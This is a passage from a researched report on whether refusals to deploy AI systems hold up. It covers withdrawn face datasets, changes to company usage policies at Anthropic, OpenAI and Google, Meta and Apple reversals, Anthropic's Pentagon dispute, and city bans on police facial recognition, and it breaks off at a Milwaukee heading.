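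Kawakami and colleagues show that internal refusals happen and describe some of the ways they come about, but they cannot show how common they are. They approached 19 agencies that were considering or using AI, or had stopped using it, and only three took part. They thought these three were probably more advanced than most in their thinking about AI. Most of the interviewees wanted their agencies to use more AI, and some may have been guarded about past disputes. The list of 19 would not have included an agency that rejected AI before any website or news article mentioned its interest.

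### Systems that come back

Chappidi and Singh concluded that abandoned systems are likely to return. Many of their survey respondents expected their organisation to revisit an abandoned project, for example if it had more time, more staff or a closer partnership with front-line organisations. They also found revived systems among the database entries they had discarded. Malta, for instance, stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

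HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, is a less convincing example. It removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept selling the rest. Chappidi and Singh treated this as a system returning after a change, but it counts as a refusal if the decision was about the facial analysis feature rather than the whole product.

None of this shows how often withdrawn systems return. Organisations that expect to revisit a project may not revive it, and Chappidi and Singh's count of 91 withdrawals excludes the systems they knew had come back. Nobody appears to have checked how many of those 91 stayed withdrawn. Checking would take fairly little work because the original reports name the organisations, but it would still miss systems that returned quietly.

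PredPol, a predictive policing product that dozens of US police departments used, is the best-documented reappearance. According to Johnson and colleagues, cities such as Palo Alto dropped their contracts, but public records requests revealed that the company still had contracts with dozens of others, many of them previously undisclosed. After the Los Angeles Police Department stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. It had called itself "The Predictive Policing Company", but its new slogan was "Data-Driven Community Policing". The maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system, SoundThinking, acquired intellectual property from Geolitica in 2023. SoundThinking was still maintaining versions of the predictive policing algorithms when Johnson and colleagues wrote their paper.

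The Los Angeles police had authority over their own use of PredPol, but not over its developer or other police departments. After losing the department as a customer, the company still had a working product and good reason to sell it under a less controversial name. It also had little legal reason to stop. Johnson and colleagues found that all the relevant bans in their cases restricted the use of a technology, not its development. They also noted that when Arkansas lost in court over its home care algorithm, the state, not the outside developer, paid the settlement.

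The change of name and owner makes a refusal harder to check. If a police department had recorded only that it would no longer use PredPol, an auditor who searched its later contracts for that name would miss a descendant of the software bought from SoundThinking. Pittsburgh's ban avoids this problem because it covers predictive policing under any name, though officials could still argue about whether a new product counts as predictive policing.

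Johnson and colleagues showed that the technology survived, but not that any department that had dropped PredPol later bought it back. Showing that would mean tracing a particular department's purchases. They count PredPol among their 24 withdrawals because at least one police department stopped using it. Their total therefore includes a product that remained on sale, so it is weak evidence of how many systems disappeared for good.

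### The afterlife of withdrawn datasets

Researchers can trace datasets more easily than software, because scientific papers usually name the datasets they use. The best-known study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), analysed 946 papers that cited any of three datasets of faces and people, or datasets and models derived from them. The creators of two of the three had withdrawn them in 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the images and how others were using them. These two were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of face images, and DukeMTMC, which researchers used to develop software for tracking people across several cameras.

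Researchers kept using the MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC datasets after they were withdrawn. In a 20% sample, Peng and colleagues found that papers published in 2020 had used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Some of these researchers had probably started work before the withdrawals, but Peng and colleagues regarded their counts as minimums because they had no systematic way to find every derivative.

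The data survived because other people had copies. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from file-sharing and archive sites. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained its images. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives, at least 116 of which used derivatives. It called the removal "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns". Twenty code repositories also offered models already trained on MS-Celeb-1M, so programmers could benefit from the withdrawn faces without downloading them.

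The creators had also left a poor record of their decisions. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over", which gave people no reason to stop using existing copies. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised unofficially for breaking the rules on research with human subjects. The licence prohibiting redistribution of MS-Celeb-1M was on the dataset's website and disappeared when the site came down. Anyone who found a copy in 2020 would have seen neither an official explanation nor the original restrictions. Peng and colleagues thought this confusion may have contributed to the continued use, though they could not separate its effect from that of the surviving copies.

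One remedy is to leave a notice where the data used to be. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Tiny Images, an image dataset whose page on the website Papers with Code carried a warning that its creators had retracted it and that nobody should use it. Reviewers as well as researchers would learn from such a notice that there was a problem.

Some critics of these datasets oppose withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) audited LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images, and found serious problems. But it argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because closure does little about the underlying problems and makes the data harder for other researchers to examine. A permanent notice would answer part of this objection by preserving the reasons for the withdrawal, but auditors would still need a way to see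 the images.

Tracing the papers that use a dataset also misses most commercial use, because a company that trains a product on DukeMTMC does not have to publish a paper or cite the dataset. The method also cannot find a dataset that its creators decided never to release, because no later paper could have used it.

Retracted scientific papers offer a more recent test of whether notices work. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a research index, listed 397 of them and correctly marked 392 as retracted. Still, 212 of the 400 were cited in at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may have been critical. The researchers tried to check how later authors had used the retracted papers, but the check failed its accuracy test.

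Retraction warnings were much scarcer in the training data. The researchers estimated that the peS2o corpus contained about 12,200 of the 38,422 retracted papers they searched for. They checked 145 of these and found no mention of the retraction in the corpus for 79% of them. A language model trained on peS2o would learn from most of those papers without encountering the warning.

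## How companies' published refusals have held up

The MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC datasets were withdrawn with little explanation. Companies that sell AI tend to provide more, because they publish usage policies that state what customers may do with a product. If a company keeps its old policies online, anyone can track how the wording of a refusal changes.

### Anthropic's rules on political campaigning

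Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists five versions of its usage policy since September 2023. The first, the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), prohibited businesses from using Claude for political campaigning or lobbying, including targeted campaigns to influence elections and any political advocacy. The policy included no specific reason for the ban.

In June 2024, five months before a presidential election, Anthropic extended the ban to all users. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited promoting a candidate, party, issue or position, as well as lobbying officials. Read literally, this covered a resident who wanted help with a leaflet about a bus route.

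Anthropic narrowed the ban the following year and explained why in *Usage policy update* (2025). It had thought a broad ban appropriate because nobody knew how AI-generated content might affect democratic processes. It still considered those risks prominent, but users had complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved voter and campaign targeting. The revision was fully documented, with a date, a stated reason and both texts available for comparison.

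Anthropic's ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" lasted 14 months. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, for the marketing news site PPC Land, that the ban is missing from the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. A campaign can now apparently use Claude to write a different message for each voter, as long as it deceives nobody. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still forbids tracking people's online activity without their consent and sending voters automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin.

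| In force from | Political uses that Anthropic prohibited | Who had to comply | When Anthropic may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Targeted election campaigns, political advocacy and lobbying | Businesses | If it "discovers" a violation |
| 6 June 2024 | Promoting any candidate, party, issue or position; lobbying; election misinformation and disruption | All users | If it "learns" of a violation |
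| 15 September 2025 | Deceptive or disruptive activity; personalised vote or campaign targeting | All users | If it "learns" of a violation |
| 12 November 2026 | Deceptive or disruptive activity | All users | If it "suspects" a violation |

Journalists described the latest change in opposite ways. In the Engadget article *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, Shanklin (2026) wrote that the company was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, while Rijo emphasised the end of the blanket ban on targeting. Both were partly right, since Anthropic had added a section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake accounts and networks of fabricated news sites, and had dropped the rule on targeting. But the new policy, published on 8 October, took effect nine days after the election, so the old targeting ban still applied when Americans voted.

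Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. It attributed the company's yearly updates to changes in its models' capabilities and to customer feedback. Dropping a prohibition is more than a clarification, so anyone who relied on that description could easily have missed it.

OpenAI considered the same question that month and kept its ban. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company confirmed that nobody may use its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Under its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a campaign may ask ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to decide which voters get which message, or to write individualised messages for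 distribution, even if a human reviews each one. OpenAI's reason is that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

OpenAI also relies more on the ban than it once did. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use them. This approach depends on good enforcement, and OpenAI's was poor at first. In August 2023, Washington Post reporters found that ChatGPT readily wrote campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, months after OpenAI had prohibited this.

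Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations if that is a share of the whole sample. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that elections and voting accounted for more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day, roughly ten times the earlier share, and that misuse remained rare.

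These figures are reassuring about ordinary users but are weaker evidence about campaigns. A firm that wanted to write a million personalised messages would probably connect its own software to Claude rather than type requests into the consumer app. A few determined users can also do a lot of damage while barely changing the percentages. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which its policy already prohibited. Anthropic found these users, but outsiders can't tell how many others it missed.

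### What an archive of old policies can prove

The archive settles some questions that would otherwise depend on memory. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) gives its effective date and links to the previous version, and each older version has a notice saying it has been replaced. A political consultant who used Claude to target voters in October 2026 could not credibly argue that the rules allowed it, nor could Anthropic credibly claim that it had never prohibited targeting.

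Readers can also use old versions of a policy to check what a company says about its own changes. When Anthropic rewrote its rules for law enforcement in August 2025, it said the new language was clearer but allowed and prohibited the same things. The 2024 policy had prohibited all official law enforcement uses except back-office work and analysis to find missing persons. The current policy instead lists prohibited uses, such as predictive policing and suggesting whom to arrest, and leaves other uses open unless they harm people's liberty or rights.

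This matters for a use that neither text mentions, such as drafting a police report. In 2024, an officer would have had to argue that this was back-office work. Now the officer only has to show that it isn't on the list of prohibited uses. The two versions may lead to the same answer in most cases, but a reader could discover the change in burden only by comparing them.

An archive of policies shows what a company decided but very little about how people made the decisions. Anthropic's old policies don't identify anyone who approved the political ban or argued for keeping the targeting rule, and they don't record how often the company enforced either one. The company gave some reasons in separate announcements, but a reader has to find those and match them to the right version of the policy.

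The public policy also mentions exceptions without listing them. Since June 2024, it has allowed Anthropic to sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to the public mission and legal authorities of some government customers. The 2023 policy had no such clause. An outsider who has the public rules for a given day therefore may not know which rules applied to a particular agency.

Anthropic's archive may not contain every edit, either. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that monitors companies' terms, recorded a change to one sentence of Anthropic's policy on 6 March 2026, but Anthropic lists no new version from that month. The service classed the change as cosmetic, so Anthropic had little reason to archive it, but a company that keeps its own archive also decides which edits to include. ConductAtlas stores dated copies with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later tampering,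 so an outside archive like this is a useful check on the company's own.

A changelog, a dated list of edits, is a poor substitute for a policy's old versions. In ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's changelog, the entry for 10 January 2024 describes an update that made the usage policies clearer. The Intercept, a news site, reported that the same update had removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, a change the entry does not mention. OpenAI kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons, and told reporters that it wanted to allow some national security work.

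### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google made its best-known refusal under pressure from its own staff. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. They listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

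Google's list of refused AI uses had limits from the start. Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, and the principles allowed the list to change. The weapons entry covered technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, so it was debatable whether it applied to software that helps an army less directly.

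Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue affected at least one large decision. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The second reason makes it hard to tell how much the principles mattered. By December 2022, Google had accepted a share of JEDI's successor, a $9 billion contract divided between four companies, and had not changed the list.

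Google removed its list of four excluded AI applications on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology as widespread as mobile phones. They also wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They did not give a separate reason for dropping each exclusion. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they do not rule out any application by name.

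Google added a short note to its original 2018 announcement directing readers to the latest principles. The note did not mention weapons or surveillance, but journalists soon compared the two versions and reported what Google had removed. Human Rights Watch criticised the company for abandoning red lines it had set for itself. In December 2025, the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its new AI service for staff. The 2018 list, which no longer applied, might have allowed this because much of the service is for office work.

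Google's decision was therefore a public revision. The years before it are harder to classify, because Google took on more military work without changing the text, and outsiders could not see how its reviewers had applied the list to individual contracts. If Google had recorded those judgements and published even a summary, readers could tell whether the refusal had weakened before 2025 or had never covered that work.

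### Meta's face recognition

In November 2021, Meta announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in photos and videos on Facebook. More than a third of the site's daily users had opted in. Meta said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates, the numerical descriptions used to match faces. Jerome Pesenti, then its head of AI, cited growing public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators. That February, a judge had approved the company's $650 million settlement of a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

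Pesenti's announcement left room for some uses of face recognition, though many people took it to mean that Meta had given up the technology. He wrote that face recognition could still be valuable for a few purposes, such as helping people get back into a locked account. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Meta would keep DeepFace, the underlying software, and had not ruled out using face recognition in future products.

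Meta brought face recognition back to Facebook in October 2024, when it began testing two uses. One was to catch fraudulent adverts that use celebrities' faces, by comparing the face in a suspicious advert with the celebrity's profile pictures. The other was to let users recover their accounts with video selfies. Meta promised to delete the face data after each comparison. At first it left out Britain, the EU, South Korea, Illinois and Texas. Texas had won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta that July over the old system. Meta extended the tools to Britain and the EU in March 2025.

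Account recovery fits what Pesenti wrote in 2021, so it would be unfair to call it a broken promise. The advert checks fit less clearly, but they have a narrow purpose and Meta announced them publicly. The plan for smart glasses is harder to reconcile with that position. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature, known internally as Name Tag, to let people who wear its glasses identify others. According to an internal document the newspaper obtained, the company thought a period of political upheaval would be a good time to launch, because campaign groups would be busy with other concerns.

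Name Tag would do more than the system Meta shut down, which suggested names for faces in uploaded photos. But it would not contradict the literal terms of the 2021 decision, which concerned a feature on Facebook. Deleting the templates did make a return harder, because Meta would have to collect people's face data again. Meta's public reasons were about face recognition in general, so a reader who relied on them would have expected the refusal to cover more than it did. Meta could have avoided this by stating whether its decision applied to the product, the company or the technology.

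### Apple's abandoned photo scanning

Apple designed and announced a tool that it then refused to launch. In August 2021, it presented a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse among photos people were uploading to iCloud, its online storage service. Software on the phone would use a neural network to turn each photo into a short code and compare it with codes for images that child protection organisations had already identified. After about 30 matches, Apple staff would review the images and could report the account.

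Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that a government could force Apple to search for other material. Within two weeks, a programmer had found a version of the matching software in an existing iPhone operating system, and others had produced pairs of different images to which the software assigned the same code. Apple responded that the software they had examined was not the final version and that it had planned further checks on its servers.

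In September 2021, Apple paused its plan to scan iCloud photos for known child sexual abuse material so that it could collect feedback. That December, it removed references to the plan from its child safety page but told reporters that its position had not changed. Apple confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned the plan. Someone who relied only on the page would have reached that conclusion a year too early.

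Apple gave its fullest explanation in August 2023, after Heat Initiative, a child safety group, demanded that it bring the system back. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied in a letter that the company shared with Wired. He wrote that scanning everybody's private photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance. The critics had made much the same case in 2021. If nobody had challenged the decision, Apple would have had no obvious reason to write the letter.

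Apple has remained under pressure to scan photos. Victims of child sexual abuse sued the company in December 2024 for failing to use the scanning system it had designed, and West Virginia's attorney general sued it in February 2026 over abuse images stored in iCloud. Refusing to deploy a system can also harm people, and a company may need its written reasons in court.

When Apple dropped the plan, it also introduced an optional setting that encrypts iCloud photos so that Apple cannot read them. The encryption blocks scanning on Apple's servers, but not scanning on the phone before encryption, as the original plan proposed. The setting's availability depends on governments as well as Apple. In February 2025, the company withdrew it in Britain after the government ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data.

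### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, lists these as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term.

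Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, because AI could assemble scattered records, which the government can buy without a warrant, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because current AI is not reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and had offered to help make them more reliable. Better AI could therefore end the refusal on weapons, but it would also make the surveillance he feared easier.

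The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, called access for all lawful purposes a "simple, commonsense request" and warned that Anthropic's position could jeopardise operations. This argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's chief executive. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said it could choose another contractor.

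Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the Department of War ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the label affected customers only where they used Claude directly in contracts with the department. But the company later said it had lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

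The courts have disagreed about whether the government could punish the refusal in this way. Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued twice. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

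On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that is open about the limits it enforces is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

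On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. By then, Anthropic had been in conflict with one of the world's largest customers for nine months and was still defending both restrictions.

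That is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal has lasted, but not that it has prevented the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can buy models elsewhere, and within days of the refusal OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out both uses, though it accepted the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic had rejected. Outsiders can compare the companies' statements but cannot see how the models are used on classified networks.

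The dispute also showed how little the public could learn about Anthropic's military work from its usage policy. Amodei wrote that the military was using Claude extensively, including for operational planning. Someone who read only the 2024 policy text might have concluded that Anthropic avoided warfare almost entirely, because it prohibited using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and for designing weapons. The clause on government contracts allowed military use to differ from the public policy, but the public learned what Anthropic's limits were only because the Pentagon tried to remove them.

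### A model that Anthropic withheld

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and Anthropic feared attackers would use it. It gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Anthropic also published a system card, which is unusual for a withheld model.

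This was a partial refusal from the start. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but let selected partners use it, and hoped to release similarly capable models widely once it had better safeguards. Releasing such a model later would therefore not necessarily break the April decision. An outsider would have to check whether the safeguards were in place and who had judged them good enough.

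The US government then restricted two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through what Anthropic described as an export control directive to suspend all access to them. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June after a dispute of several weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Because these restrictions were the government's decision, lifting them did not mean that Anthropic had changed its mind about withholding Mythos Preview.

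Someone who searches for "Mythos" in a few years could easily merge these events into a story about a dangerous model that the authorities banned and then allowed. A usable record would need to name the exact model, the organisation that made the decision, and the people who still had access. It would also need to cover successors, because a developer can keep one model off the market for good and sell a more capable one a few months later.

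### New evidence or commercial pressure

Companies argue that their rules should change as they learn more. Anthropic calls its usage policy a "living document", and its 2024 ban on political advocacy looks too broad in hindsight. Google wrote its list before chatbots and general-purpose models were common products. A company that never revisited its refusals would sometimes keep people from useful tools for reasons that no longer applied. King County's prosecutors might do the same if they forgot to review their memo on police reports.

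Critics reply that companies mostly learn that a refusal is costing them money. Google dropped its exclusions when AI companies were competing for defence work. Anthropic cited feedback from users or customers in its explanations in both 2025 and 2026. A political consultant who wants to target voters is a potential customer, while the voters who receive the messages usually are not. Anthropic also promises to consult policymakers, outside experts and civil society. But it narrowed the political ban because it had decided that the ban was blocking too much legitimate work. That is a fair reason, though it is not new evidence about the risks, and Anthropic did not claim that they had fallen.

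The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Anthropic could have kept its contract by accepting one phrase, but it refused. Amodei also wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. These losses make it hard to argue that Anthropic abandons a refusal whenever it becomes expensive. They don't prove that money played no part, because a reputation for keeping promises has commercial value, especially among staff and cautious customers.

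These cases cannot show how often companies reverse their refusals. They are known mainly because somebody objected in public, as were the withdrawals that Chappidi and Singh found in an incident database. They are also hard to count, since Meta's return to face recognition, for example, could be one reversal, several or none, depending on how broadly one reads the 2021 announcement.

If companies wrote down in advance what would change their minds, outsiders could more easily tell whether a reversal came from new evidence or from pressure. OpenAI justifies its campaigning ban by saying that society needs time to adapt, but it has not specified how anyone would know that enough time had passed. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons comes closer to stating such a condition, because it rests on reliability, which engineers can test. But he gave no threshold, so if Anthropic later accepts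 such work, outsiders will have to take its word that the models have become reliable enough.

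## City and state bans on police facial recognition

Since 2019, several American cities and states have restricted police use of facial recognition, software that compares a face in a photo or video with a database of known faces. These laws are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on legally binding refusals to deploy AI. Unlike a company, which can rewrite its own usage policy at any time, a police department that wants to use the software despite a city ban needs politicians or voters to change the law, or has to find a way around it.

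Nobody appears to have counted how many of these bans governments have since weakened or repealed. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) cites a count by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, which found that four states and at least 19 cities in nine other states explicitly barred their police from using the technology to identify or track people live. The list includes Virginia, which loosened its law in 2022, so a count of laws in force can miss a partial reversal.

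Legislators can repeal a ban or add exceptions to it, and anyone can look up the vote. Police can also erode a ban without any change to its text by getting facial recognition results from another agency or a private group, and outsiders usually learn of this late.

### San Francisco

San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2019. The San Francisco Administrative Code bars city departments from obtaining, retaining, accessing or using face recognition on city-issued software or devices, or any information obtained from face recognition. Federally regulated facilities at the airport and port are exempt. A department that receives such information without asking for it does not break the law, as long as it logs the receipt in its annual surveillance report.

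The ban had little effect on the police at first, because they had stopped testing the technology in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. It was more awkward for other city employees, whose work iPhones could recognise faces. Officials had apparently forgotten this, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition*. In December 2019, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to amend the ban. The amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), lets departments keep devices with a built-in feature they cannot delete, provided nobody uses it.

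A department with such devices must certify every year that it is complying and post the certificate on its website. But a certificate based on the department's own devices could easily miss a search that an officer asked another agency to run.

An early case of this kind was ambiguous. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches* describes a bulletin in which San Francisco police asked neighbouring agencies to help find a suspect. A regional intelligence centre that received it ran the suspect's photo through facial recognition. If the police wanted only help that didn't involve facial recognition, the exception for unrequested information may have covered them.

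In other cases, officers asked for the search. In 2021, the nonprofit Secure Justice obtained documents showing that the police had outsourced searches to the regional centre and to police in nearby Daly City, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The Washington Post drew wider attention to the practice in May 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, the Post found that San Francisco police had made at least five requests, none of which produced a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had made 13. Some of Austin's requests led to arrests, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*, and San Francisco's police said they had faced no consequences from the city.

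San Francisco's police later admitted six breaches of the ban and blamed most of them on two officers, as Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports. Six searches in about five years is very few for a large city. If the figure is nearly complete, the ban prevented most of the use it targeted. But the figure includes only requests that somebody found, and Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, told the Post that police were using the technology without saying so.

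The ban is still in force, but Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, weakened the law around it. The measure lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. It also exempts police cameras and drones from the chapter of the code that contains the ban. Lawyers could dispute whether the police may now use facial recognition with those cameras, because the ban is worded to override the rest of the chapter.

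Residents can sue over a breach that the city fails to correct within 30 days, and the city pays their legal fees if they win. Secure Justice sued in 2024. In 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed removing the financial consequences for the city, arguing that they encouraged baseless and costly lawsuits. EFF replied that the right to sue and recover fees was an important safeguard in a law the city had already gradually weakened. Bultman reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* in July 2026 that Dorsey's bill was still pending. If it passes, the ban itself could stay the same, but fewer people could afford to sue over violations.

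### New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after residents learned that its police had been using it despite years of denials. The city had told the ACLU, a civil liberties group, that the department "does not employ facial recognition software". The department had no software of its own, but the ACLU obtained emails showing that officers had been sending images to the state police for analysis since 2018. The police superintendent said he had not known about this.

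The council therefore wrote its ban to cover searches run by others. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, city officials could not obtain, access or use the technology or information derived from it. They could use evidence from someone else's search only if the city had neither requested the search nor known about it. But the council removed most of the reporting and oversight procedures that were in an earlier draft, so it had little means of checking whether officials complied.

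The full ban lasted 19 months. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council revised it in a public 4–2 vote, letting police use facial recognition to investigate 39 violent crimes with a judge's approval (Insurance Journal, *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops*, 2022). Some council members had said in 2020 that the ban should last until the city had a proper policy or the technology became more reliable. The new rules arguably met the first condition, but supporters mainly argued that police needed the technology to fight crime. The ACLU of Louisiana countered in *ACLU Louisiana Issues Statement After New Orleans City Council Reverses Surveillance* that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence it would reduce violence.

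Under the 2022 rules, officers had to send a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The department also had to report its searches to the council. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) found 15 requests in those reports, including one in an identity fraud case that had been turned down. A reader of the reports would reasonably have concluded that the police seldom used facial recognition and that the limits were working.

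The police were also getting matches from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former officer, Bryan Lagarde. From early 2023, its network of more than 200 facial recognition cameras scanned for people on Lagarde's list, and an app sent their names and locations to officers' phones. The Post found that the alerts played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. The department's reports to the council mentioned none of these cases. They covered only searches at the state centre, the route the council had authorised, and may have been accurate about those.

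Some of the evidence had been public for two years, because Lagarde posted about successful matches on Facebook. He told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about the technology from the start. The Post compared his Facebook posts with police reports and court records, and began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. In April, after a captain had identified the alerts as a potential problem, Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn them off.

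Some officials denied that the police had broken the law, because the city neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde. Jason Williams, the district attorney, who had championed the 2020 ban as a councilman, said a tip from Lagarde was no different from a call by a neighbour who had looked out of her window. His comparison fits an unprompted tip, but police often asked Lagarde for help. In one case, a detective sent him pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA found a possible name, and later its cameras spotted the man and alerted the police. The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify him but did not mention facial recognition.

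The council then considered an ordinance to authorise live facial recognition. According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), a councilman running for mayor withdrew it, and his campaign said it needed further study. So the 2022 limits remained. However, *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails in which officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025. When a privacy researcher complained, the department replied that these requests were not a "use" of facial recognition.

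Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, and he acknowledged that he had no proof of use after November. The emails are still good evidence that turning off the alerts did not end the searches. They also show why a ban should define "use" to include asking someone else to search.

### Virginia

In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a state law expressly authorised it. The legislature passed such a law in 2022. Police may now use facial recognition for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, if the software meets an accuracy standard, but may not use it to track people in public in real time. They must also publish yearly figures on their searches.

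The 2021 law therefore worked more like a pause than a permanent ban. Supporters of the technology had to win a vote before police could use it, and the vote left a clear record of what changed. The yearly figures have the same weakness as the New Orleans reports, because they can include only the searches that police record.

### Milwaukee

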